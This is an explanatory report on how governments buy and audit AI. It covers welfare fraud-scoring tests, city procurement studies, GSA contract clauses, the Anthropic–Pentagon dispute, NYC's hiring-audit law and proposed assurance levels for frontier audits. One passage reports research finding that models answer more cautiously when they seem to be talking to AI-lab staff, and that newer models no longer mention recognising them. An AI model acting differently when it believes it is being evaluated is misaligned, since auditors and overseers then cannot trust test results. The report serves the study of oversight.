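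All of these calculations assume that the software gives a yes-or-no answer. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that developers of narrow tools define the task in advance, so others can count errors and break them down by group. A general-purpose model may instead write a paragraph about why a claimant's account seems inconsistent. Many different paragraphs could be acceptable, and one with no false statements can still mislead by omission. The welfare office could require every such product to end with a flag or no flag and apply its limits to that, but it would still have no test for the written reasons, which may influence the caseworker just as much.

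### Test data and later changes

The vendor's own test data may come from a city with different claimants, so the clause uses the office's closed cases. But the office finds fraud only where it looks, and the clause treats every undetected fraud as an honest claim. If investigators have rarely checked one group, the clause may count a correct flag on a fraudster in that group as a false positive. The office could correct for this by having investigators check a random sample of claims whatever their score, though this would take staff time. The office also has to know each claimant's ethnic group, which it may never have recorded.

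Tests of small groups need data from a longer period. Suppose software has a true false-positive rate of 2 per cent in every group, and one group makes only 500 honest claims a year. In about one annual test out of 13, that group's measured rate would differ from 2 per cent by more than one point by chance alone, and the vendor would fail despite having done nothing wrong. Using three years of claims would reduce the chance of this to less than one in 100. If a contract sets a threshold but no minimum sample, the parties are likely to dispute the statistics when a result is unfavourable to one of them.

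Software also changes after the sale. The vendor may retrain the model or lower the score at which it flags a claim, and last spring's test then describes a product that the office no longer uses. If the tool is built on another company's general-purpose model, that company may also retire the model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that notice of a retirement is not enough, and that a buyer should also get access to the replacement and the right to test it. The sixth term of the welfare office's clause does this by keeping the old version in use until the test is complete. Vendors can reasonably object that running an old version for each slow customer costs money and may delay a security fix. A practical contract would make an exception for urgent fixes and let the office test them afterwards.

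### How American cities buy AI

Few cities negotiate anything like this. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in information technology or innovation departments, and five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. The researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledge that the sample leans towards large cities and probably does not represent most local governments.

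According to the interviewees, most AI reached their cities without formal bidding. Employees could buy cheap tools with a government payment card or sign up for free versions. Cities also accepted donated software or joined contracts that another government had already negotiated. In these cases, the city often accepted the vendor's terms without negotiating. One technology director said that departments could buy tools below a price limit without his office knowing. A cheap tool can still do a lot of harm, but purchases below the limit can bypass the city's standard contract, so a better clause in that contract would not cover them.

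Vendors also added AI to products that cities already had under contract. Six interviewees described trouble turning off AI features in software that their cities depended on.

Cities that did negotiate had to sign before they could use the system. Three employees regretted agreeing to terms whose harm appeared only after the software was in use, and cities seldom reopened a contract. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract limited it to five support calls. An acceptance test like the one in the fourth term would let a buyer leave the contract after signing, provided the vendor agrees to include it.

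Many vendors did not cooperate even with simpler requests. Three interviewees asked for accuracy figures by demographic group, which the welfare office would need for its test, and the vendors refused. Other vendors declined to answer questions about their systems because the information was their intellectual property. These employees knew what to ask but had too little bargaining power to get an answer, and a statistician on the staff would not have changed that.

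Other cities received figures they could not interpret. A privacy specialist whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer said she asked a vendor for its R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know whether the answer was good. She wanted someone with the "technical acumen" to say what error rate was acceptable. Several of her peers wanted outsiders to set clear thresholds, but the organisations that write procurement guidance had deliberately left that to each city.

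Reviewers' authority within their city also mattered. Rebecca, another interviewee, rejected a product after the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. Her city's policy made an AI review a condition of purchase, and she had the power to decide. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and their cities often bought products that did not meet their standards.

Four interviewees evaluated systems on their own after purchase. One department wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff devised their own measures. Seven interviewees thought the vendor should do the monitoring and auditing. That would save the city work, but a vendor has little reason to report a result that might make it lose the contract.

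### Shared templates

Cities have tried to save effort by working together to write questions and contract terms. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments (unrelated to the research organisation GovAI), publishes a vendor agreement that a city can attach to its own contract. It requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents and fix them, and to give the city a way to monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities in the interview study planned to adopt only the terms that mattered most to them.

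The agreement helps a city that would not have thought to ask for an audit right. It does not specify what an audit should check, so the welfare office would still have to supply the 2 per cent figure, the definition of an honest claim and the minimum sample.

The coalition's other main template is a fact sheet with 23 open questions for vendors about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public organisations use it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each answer from one to three with a published rubric and settled disagreements by discussion. The team partnered with the coalition's leaders, which gave it access to restricted sheets but meant it was not fully independent.

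Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. Vendors were asked directly about performance results, but 21 sheets contained none, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Other vendors reported figures that a buyer could not check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the welfare office's vendor gave that answer, the office could expect about 5,000 wrong decisions in 50,000 claims but would not know how many were honest people flagged and how many were frauds missed.

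Kuehnert and colleagues attribute much of this to the sheets being public. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry that serves as a catalogue for potential customers, so vendors wrote their sheets as advertisements. Competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can read the registry too. Some public employees didn't want technical detail, and one said she only cared how a product solved the problem. The coalition's review mainly checks that a sheet is complete, not that its answers are accurate.

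The researchers do not conclude that the sheets are useless. Even a vague answer can show a buyer what to ask next. For example, if a vendor says it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who reviews what, and how often they overrule the software. One privacy specialist reported that a vendor had disclosed more because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. But a buyer has to recognise that an answer is vague before it can follow up, so the sheets are less useful to the agencies that most need help.

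The European Union has its own model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, which procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. One version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary. Buyers attach them to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover matters such as payment and liability, and fill in annexes describing the particular system, including how accurate it must be. A European benefits agency would therefore start with an accuracy duty that a lawyer has already drafted, but would have to set the figure itself. There is little published evidence on how often buyers use the clauses or what they write in the annexes.

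### Federal contracts in the United States

American federal agencies have more bargaining power than any city, and they buy AI under written policy. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its Biden-era AI memoranda with two new ones. M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people, assess its likely impact and monitor it in use. M-25-22, which covers purchases, requires agencies to write contracts that let them carry out those duties, protect government data and avoid dependence on a single vendor. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, on contract terms for the truthfulness and political neutrality of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

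The memoranda bind agencies and reach vendors only through contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has written a standard clause for LLMs. The first draft, released in March 2026, covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance standards, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Companies objected strongly. The June redraft protected trade secrets from the documentation duties and required GSA to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating the contract for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected, including to the term "unbiased AI principles", Will (2026)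 reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA has not given dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another public comment period.

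The clause covers products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It would not cover the welfare office's software, even if a federal agency bought it, unless the vendor had built the software on an LLM. A conventional scoring model can harm a claimant as much as an LLM can, but an agency buying one has to write its own terms under the OMB memoranda.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes much of the final wording. The term "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone. The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades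 its performance, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

The government can run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. GSA also set a cap of 25 per cent of the affected order on the decommissioning costs a contractor owes after a termination for cause.

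Industry thus won softer duties, while the government kept a broad right to test and gained a broader right to stop using the product. Whether this exchange is good for the public depends on who does the testing. "Reasonable efforts" is another general phrase, and it will be hard to prove a breach by a contractor that has made some effort. The contractor also must report an increase in bias only if it measures bias, and the wording that Will quotes contains no measure or threshold for it. An agency with its own evaluators could choose a measure, test each new version and suspend a model that did badly, without proving a breach. An agency without evaluators has the same rights but would probably learn of a problem from the contractor or the newspapers.

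Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Zava recommends the clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model and testing by the buyer to private companies, but warns them not to expect GSA's bargaining power. A city of 100,000 people also lacks that power.

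Where the clause applies, it also overrides any conflicting vendor policies or terms of service, which AI companies use to restrict what their customers may do. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a dispute over such restrictions as background to the March draft.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contract terms can also limit the buyer. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". Officials said they had no wish to use Claude in either of the prohibited ways, but that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier's policy, should govern military operations.

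Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the chain of command is not enough protection. He told a *New York Times* podcast that constitutional safeguards in the military rely partly on people who would refuse an illegal order, and that fully autonomous weapons might remove those people. *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this argument and relays Bloomberg's reporting on the dispute. A legal scholar told Bloomberg that companies had to assert their own usage policies because Congress had not said how the Pentagon should treat AI in weapons.

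Unlike the welfare office, which cannot see inside its vendor's model, Anthropic was a vendor that could not see what its customer, the Pentagon, did with Claude. A Pentagon worker told Bloomberg that Anthropic would never learn everything about how the military used Claude in secret or live operations, regardless of its policy or its ability to audit. To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have needed an agreed definition of human involvement and records of particular operations. Without the records, it could not have shown a breach, even with the best definition and weapons experts on staff.

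A limit that the seller cannot check may still have some effect. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who knows that a use is forbidden may refuse to approve it. The Pentagon was determined to remove the restrictions, which suggests that it expected them to get in its way, although officials may have objected on principle to a company setting terms for the armed forces. How often the restrictions changed what a unit did is unclear under either explanation.

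On 24 February Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until that Friday to drop the restrictions, and that he might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Anthropic refused. The administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a company from military contracts and keep other contractors from using its products in their work.

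Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for the company and permanently blocked the measures before her. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). As *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the ruling, the government may reject a seller's terms as a customer, but it may not use powers from outside the contract to punish the seller for insisting on them and criticising the government in public.

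The second case concerned a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

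The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. If the September ruling stands, a seller that insists on a usage limit risks losing the contract, and the government may also be able to exclude it from other military work. A complete victory for Anthropic would remove the threat of wider exclusion but would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the limit. Lin's order left the military free to stop using Claude and buy from a company with fewer conditions.

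## Turning a framework into an audit

The limits in the welfare office's contract have an effect only if someone checks whether the software stays within them. The office can check this itself or hire an auditor, someone outside the team responsible for the system who assesses it against stated criteria. An audit doesn't require a purchase contract, since a company that says it follows a voluntary framework can ask an auditor to compare its conduct with that framework.

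### Evaluations, compliance audits and assurance opinions

An evaluation is a measurement. Suppose an engineer runs the welfare office's software on last year's closed claims and finds that it flags 1.1 per cent of honest claimants in one ethnic group and 1.9 per cent in another. The engineer has to know how to measure the 0.8-point gap, but does not have to judge whether it is acceptable.

A compliance audit compares evidence with settled criteria. The office's contract allows a gap of up to one point, so the software passes. If the contract had only cited the NIST framework, the auditor would have the same measurement but no limit to compare it with.

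An assurance opinion states how confident the auditor is, so that people who haven't seen the evidence can decide how much to rely on the conclusion. Auditors in other industries give "reasonable" assurance after extensive work and "limited" assurance after less. With limited assurance, they typically report that they found no sign of a problem, which is weaker than saying there is none. To conclude that the software met its limits all year, an auditor would also need evidence that nobody changed its settings between tests.

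AI audits often lack settled criteria. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues consider compliance audits ideal where they are possible but premature in many areas, because standards are still emerging. They therefore count evaluations as part of auditing. This is practical, but it lets a company describe a few weeks of capability tests as an audit, and customers may assume the company has met some standard.

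Companies also audit themselves. Their internal teams can often see more than an outsider, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that the public does not regard these audits as independent. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

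### From scope to report

An audit starts with its scope, which covers the system, version, period and risks to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, describes several ways a badly chosen scope can lead an auditor to misjudge the risk, even if the findings are accurate. The auditor may test a company's best-known model while a riskier one runs internally, or test one configuration while customers use another. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may carry them out once a developer connects it to other software. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

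The welfare office's auditor could make a similar mistake by testing the software at one cut-off score when caseworkers use a lower one. No checklist covers every such possibility, so someone who knows how the office works has to ask what else could hurt a claimant.

The auditor next needs criteria, which here come from the contract. An auditor who has only a general framework must write the criteria, and in doing so decides what the framework means. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough. An auditor can use the company's own policy instead, but the audit then shows only that the company followed that policy.

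The auditor then needs access. With "black-box" access, they can send inputs to the system and read its outputs, which is enough to calculate a false-positive rate. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the system reaches its answers, such as the written reasoning that some models produce first. "White-box" access covers all of the model's internal workings. Access to training data, logs, documents and interviews is additional to these. If the welfare software's error rate doubled in March, an auditor with black-box access could measure the rise, but would need the vendor's records to explain it.

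Companies may refuse some of an auditor's requests, and the auditor has to judge whether a missing record matters. Financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds important evidence. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses without justification.

Running the tests can be routine once someone has designed them. It is harder to judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, under conditions like those of real use, especially in the short time evaluators have. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators of frontier models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, and they lose some of that time to software faults, tight usage limits and models that change halfway through.

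The model may also behave differently during a test. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not know how to solve this. An auditor therefore has to estimate how far a good result would apply outside the test.

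The auditor then has to turn the results into a finding, which means ruling out noise in borderline results and deciding whether a failure is large enough to matter. In financial auditing, an error is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decisions. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. For instance, they do not agree on how much a model's abilities must change before an earlier audit stops being valid.

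Finally, the auditor writes a report. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope and anything left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommended repairs. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor records any objections that remain. The published version may be only a summary, so the auditor also has to judge whether it fairly represents the full report.

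### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most closely studied AI audit requirement. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score, rank or sort candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. They must get a "bias audit" from an independent auditor each year, publish a summary of it on their website, and tell candidates that they use the software.

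The auditor calculates the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule, for each racial group, each sex and each combination of the two. If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Unlike the 1978 guidelines, Local Law 144 has no threshold. An employer whose software selects women at 40 per cent of the rate for men complies with the law if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws.

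The bias audit is an evaluation that must be published. The city's rules specify the formula and the data an auditor may use. They leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this a job seeker could find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew most of the sample from organisations that had hired Cornell graduates. They checked what the students found, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

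| | Employers | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers explain that nobody outside the companies can know whether the other 380 broke the law. An employer may not use such software, may email its notice to people after they apply, or may have decided that the law does not cover the way it uses the software.

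The law leaves a lot of room for that decision. It covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's definition, a score counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy the same product and have different duties because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

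Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, "null compliance". A team of statisticians would have had the same difficulty as the students, because the missing information was inside the companies. Counting them would require the power to inspect employers' hiring records, or a definition that does not depend on what employers say about their own decisions. The law did affect at least one employer, which told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

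The published reports also looked surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said many or even most hiring tools on the market would fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This is plausible because, by the researchers' calculation, an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. These auditors had done their job, but the law had no public register that would have shown which reports were missing.

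### What the published audits contained

The reports themselves reveal more about auditors' skill. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, 44 in total. These contained 116 audits, each for one tool and type of job. In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier finding that very few individual ratios were low, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more.

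In 54 per cent of the audits, including some of those just mentioned, at least one ratio was above 1. The law's formula cannot produce such a ratio, because it divides every group's rate by the highest rate. If 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, and an auditor who reports 1.25 for men has wrongly divided by the women's rate. Gerchick and colleagues trace most of these cases to different interpretations of which groups count when an auditor looks for the highest rate. For example, an auditor might leave out a very small group at that stage but still publish its ratio.

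The law also lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful result, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. Some auditors produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal for every group whatever the hiring software does, so these audits did not test the software. A competent reviewer would have seen this and rejected the result, but the law does not require anyone to approve an audit before publication, and it defines test data only as data that does not come from real use.

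Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose the software advances 50 per cent of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, a ratio of 0.90. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

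Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. The rules require an auditor to disclose the number of missing applicants but not to explain how it affects the result.

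The researchers conclude that rule-breaking explains only a small part of what they found, and that an audit can follow every rule and still be incomplete or inaccurate. Auditors with more skill would have avoided the random scores and probably warned readers about the missing data, but they could not have forced an employer to hand over better data or publish a bad result.

### One problem or seventeen

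In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

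The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Several instances may involve the same company, and none is an established violation.

Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a rule's effect depends on who checks compliance. Under the same law, and looking at the same companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 times as many possible problems as the agency's. The Comptroller's staff may have applied a stricter standard, or the agency's may have been in a hurry. But nothing suggests that the better review took rare technical knowledge, because the Comptroller's office audits government programmes of all kinds. A careful official with a checklist and enough time can find out whether an employer has posted a notice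 and a recent audit with the required figures, though recognising random test scores takes more training.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports from the audit that the agency received only two complaints in two years, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. Better call handling would help, and it requires no knowledge of AI. But rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, and an employer that has decided the law does not apply will not have told them. The agency could therefore still receive few complaints even if it trained all its staff in statistics.

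The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, citing its increased funding and staffing and a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. With more people, the agency can check more than 32 companies, and do so more carefully. Changing the definition that lets employers exclude themselves is still up to the city's lawmakers and rule-writers.

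### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

An auditor of a frontier developer has no formula like New York's to start from and has much more to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes decisions. Because few audits could cover all that, they propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor has checked and how much the auditor has taken on trust. The costs below are the researchers' rough estimates.

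| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a model, some of its reasoning, selected documents | Standard tests found no evidence of a particular danger in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; false or mistaken statements by the company |
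| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, full safety documents, staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; deliberate concealment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and major decisions as they happen | The company did no large training run that it failed to disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
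| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it had tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company says it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found little risk. At level 1, the auditor reads that statement and runs some tests of their own. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and ask staff what happened when a result was worrying. At level 3, they can follow the testing as it happens and examine any other model. At level 4, they also check computing records and hardware for a model the company has hidden.

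The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are poor. A favourable report at level 1 provides little evidence about models outside its scope, and the researchers warn that it goes out of date quickly.

In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and counted among the first examples METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of 2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027, but only if large investments in new methods began soon.

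The shortage of skilled people is therefore only one of the obstacles to audits at the higher levels. A level 3 auditor needs permission to look at everything and a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power, which is still a research problem. The requirements at level 2 are closer to ordinary work: agreed test methods, protection for trade secrets, and enough qualified people for several months.

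Staffing also changes with the audit level. One organisation or a small team can do a level 1 audit. At level 2, a lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit and hires specialists in fields such as security and biosafety. Level 3 needs multiple audit organisations over several years, and level 4 probably needs government participation and people with security clearances.

### Whether auditors must match developers role for role

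Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, believes that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. He told Krywko that nobody can audit a role without one. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

Suppose a data engineer at the welfare office's vendor deleted every past claim with a missing income figure before training the software. People with irregular work would be more likely to have such gaps, so the software would learn little about them. A statistician who sees only the cleaned data could miss this, but another data engineer would probably ask what the vendor had deleted.

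But auditors in established professions, such as a bank's financial auditors, do not bring a counterpart for every trader and programmer. Financial auditors examine a sample of transactions, test the controls meant to catch mistakes, and call in specialists for particular questions, such as an actuary to value pension obligations. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their computer systems, are usually a small team testing a large organisation. They can copy a customer database to show that it is exposed, without having a database administrator on the team.

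Sampling works well for problems that recur, but frontier audits are partly about rare events. If 5 per cent of a company's many release records lack a safety check, an auditor who draws 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If a company hid a single dangerous training run among 1,000, a random sample of 60 would have a 6 per cent chance of including it, assuming the run appears in the records at all.

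Sampling also needs good records. Companies have kept accounts in a similar form for generations, so an auditor can pick an invoice and follow it through the books. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation of their data and tests as optional because they work quickly and on several projects at once. If nobody wrote down why the team changed a safety filter, an auditor has to ask the person who changed it. This supports Chiodo's preference for people over documents.

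The other fields also show what can go wrong when auditors know too little. If penetration testers fail to break in, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. In aviation, Brundage and colleagues partly blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on excessive self-certification and deference to the manufacturer, and warn that overseers without their own expertise can become "rubber stamps". Expertise alone is not enough, since Enron's auditors had plenty of accountants but depended on Enron's fees.

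Chiodo's requirement seems too strict for most audits. A more workable rule would require the team to include someone competent in each kind of work its conclusion depends on. To check the welfare office's 2 per cent limit, the team needs a statistician and someone who knows how the office closes claims, but not the designer of the software's screens. A conclusion that a whole frontier company has its risks under control depends on far more of the company's work, and at level 3 the team might come close to what Chiodo describes.

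### How many auditors there are

Either version requires people whom AI developers also want to hire. Brundage and colleagues describe a "small pool of technical experts", many of whom own shares in the companies they would have to assess. Excluding everyone with a financial stake might leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar experts only from leading audits of companies whose shares they hold, and have them disclose those shares if they take part in another role.

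The available figures mostly count organisations and don't provide a reliable count of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators of frontier AI, and add the government institutes in the United States and Britain. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditing firms for Local Law 144, three of which produced 56 per cent of the reports. A firm on either list could have two qualified people or fifty, and the second list leaves out any firm whose clients never published a report.

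A better count would first need an agreed definition of an AI auditor. AI auditing has no equivalent of the accountant's licence, so researchers would have to decide whether to include a biologist who helps with one evaluation a year, or a consultant who can check a hiring tool but not a frontier model. The number of audits possible also depends on how deep they go, because the people who could do ten at level 1 might manage only two or three at level 2.

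The cost estimates give a rough idea of how many people audits would require. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, and the whole price of an audit goes on staff, a level 1 audit would take between one and two years of one person's work. Auditing ten developers twice a year would then take the equivalent of 20 to 40 full-time people, or fewer if part of the price covered computing. Any large accounting firm employs many times that number, but this small group would be hard to assemble because it would have to include experts in machine learning, cybersecurity, biological weapons and corporate governance, all independent of the companies and available when a new model is ready.

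Auditing ordinary AI products would take many more people, though each audit requires less expertise. Gerchick and colleagues found bias audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies, though nearly all 500 use software to track job applicants. If New York City enforced its bias audit law against everyone the law might cover, 11 audit firms could soon have more work than they could do properly.

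Legislators may create that kind of demand elsewhere. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Brundage and colleagues call for regular public reports on how much audit capacity exists, how fast it is growing and how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They want regulators to have realistic estimates before setting requirements, because demanding more audits than qualified people can do encourages auditors to cut corners.

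## Staff, pay and budgets in the public bodies that oversee AI

Governments employ some of these specialists themselves. Public bodies in Washington, Brussels and London test frontier models and write guidance, and the one in Brussels also enforces the law. Their published staff numbers are hard to compare because the three bodies do different jobs.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
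|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Testing models, research, voluntary standards, advice to agencies | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models, guidance, support for AI innovation | Testing models, research, advice to government |
| Power over companies | None | Can demand documents and access, restrict models and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) | None |
| Money | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | €46.5 million, or $55 million (reported in autumn 2025) | £100 million, or $135 million, at launch in 2023; about $80–90 million a year by 2026 |
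| Total staff | Less than a third of the UK figure (mid-2026) | More than 140 (spring 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Unclear | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit (spring 2026) | About 90 (August 2025) |
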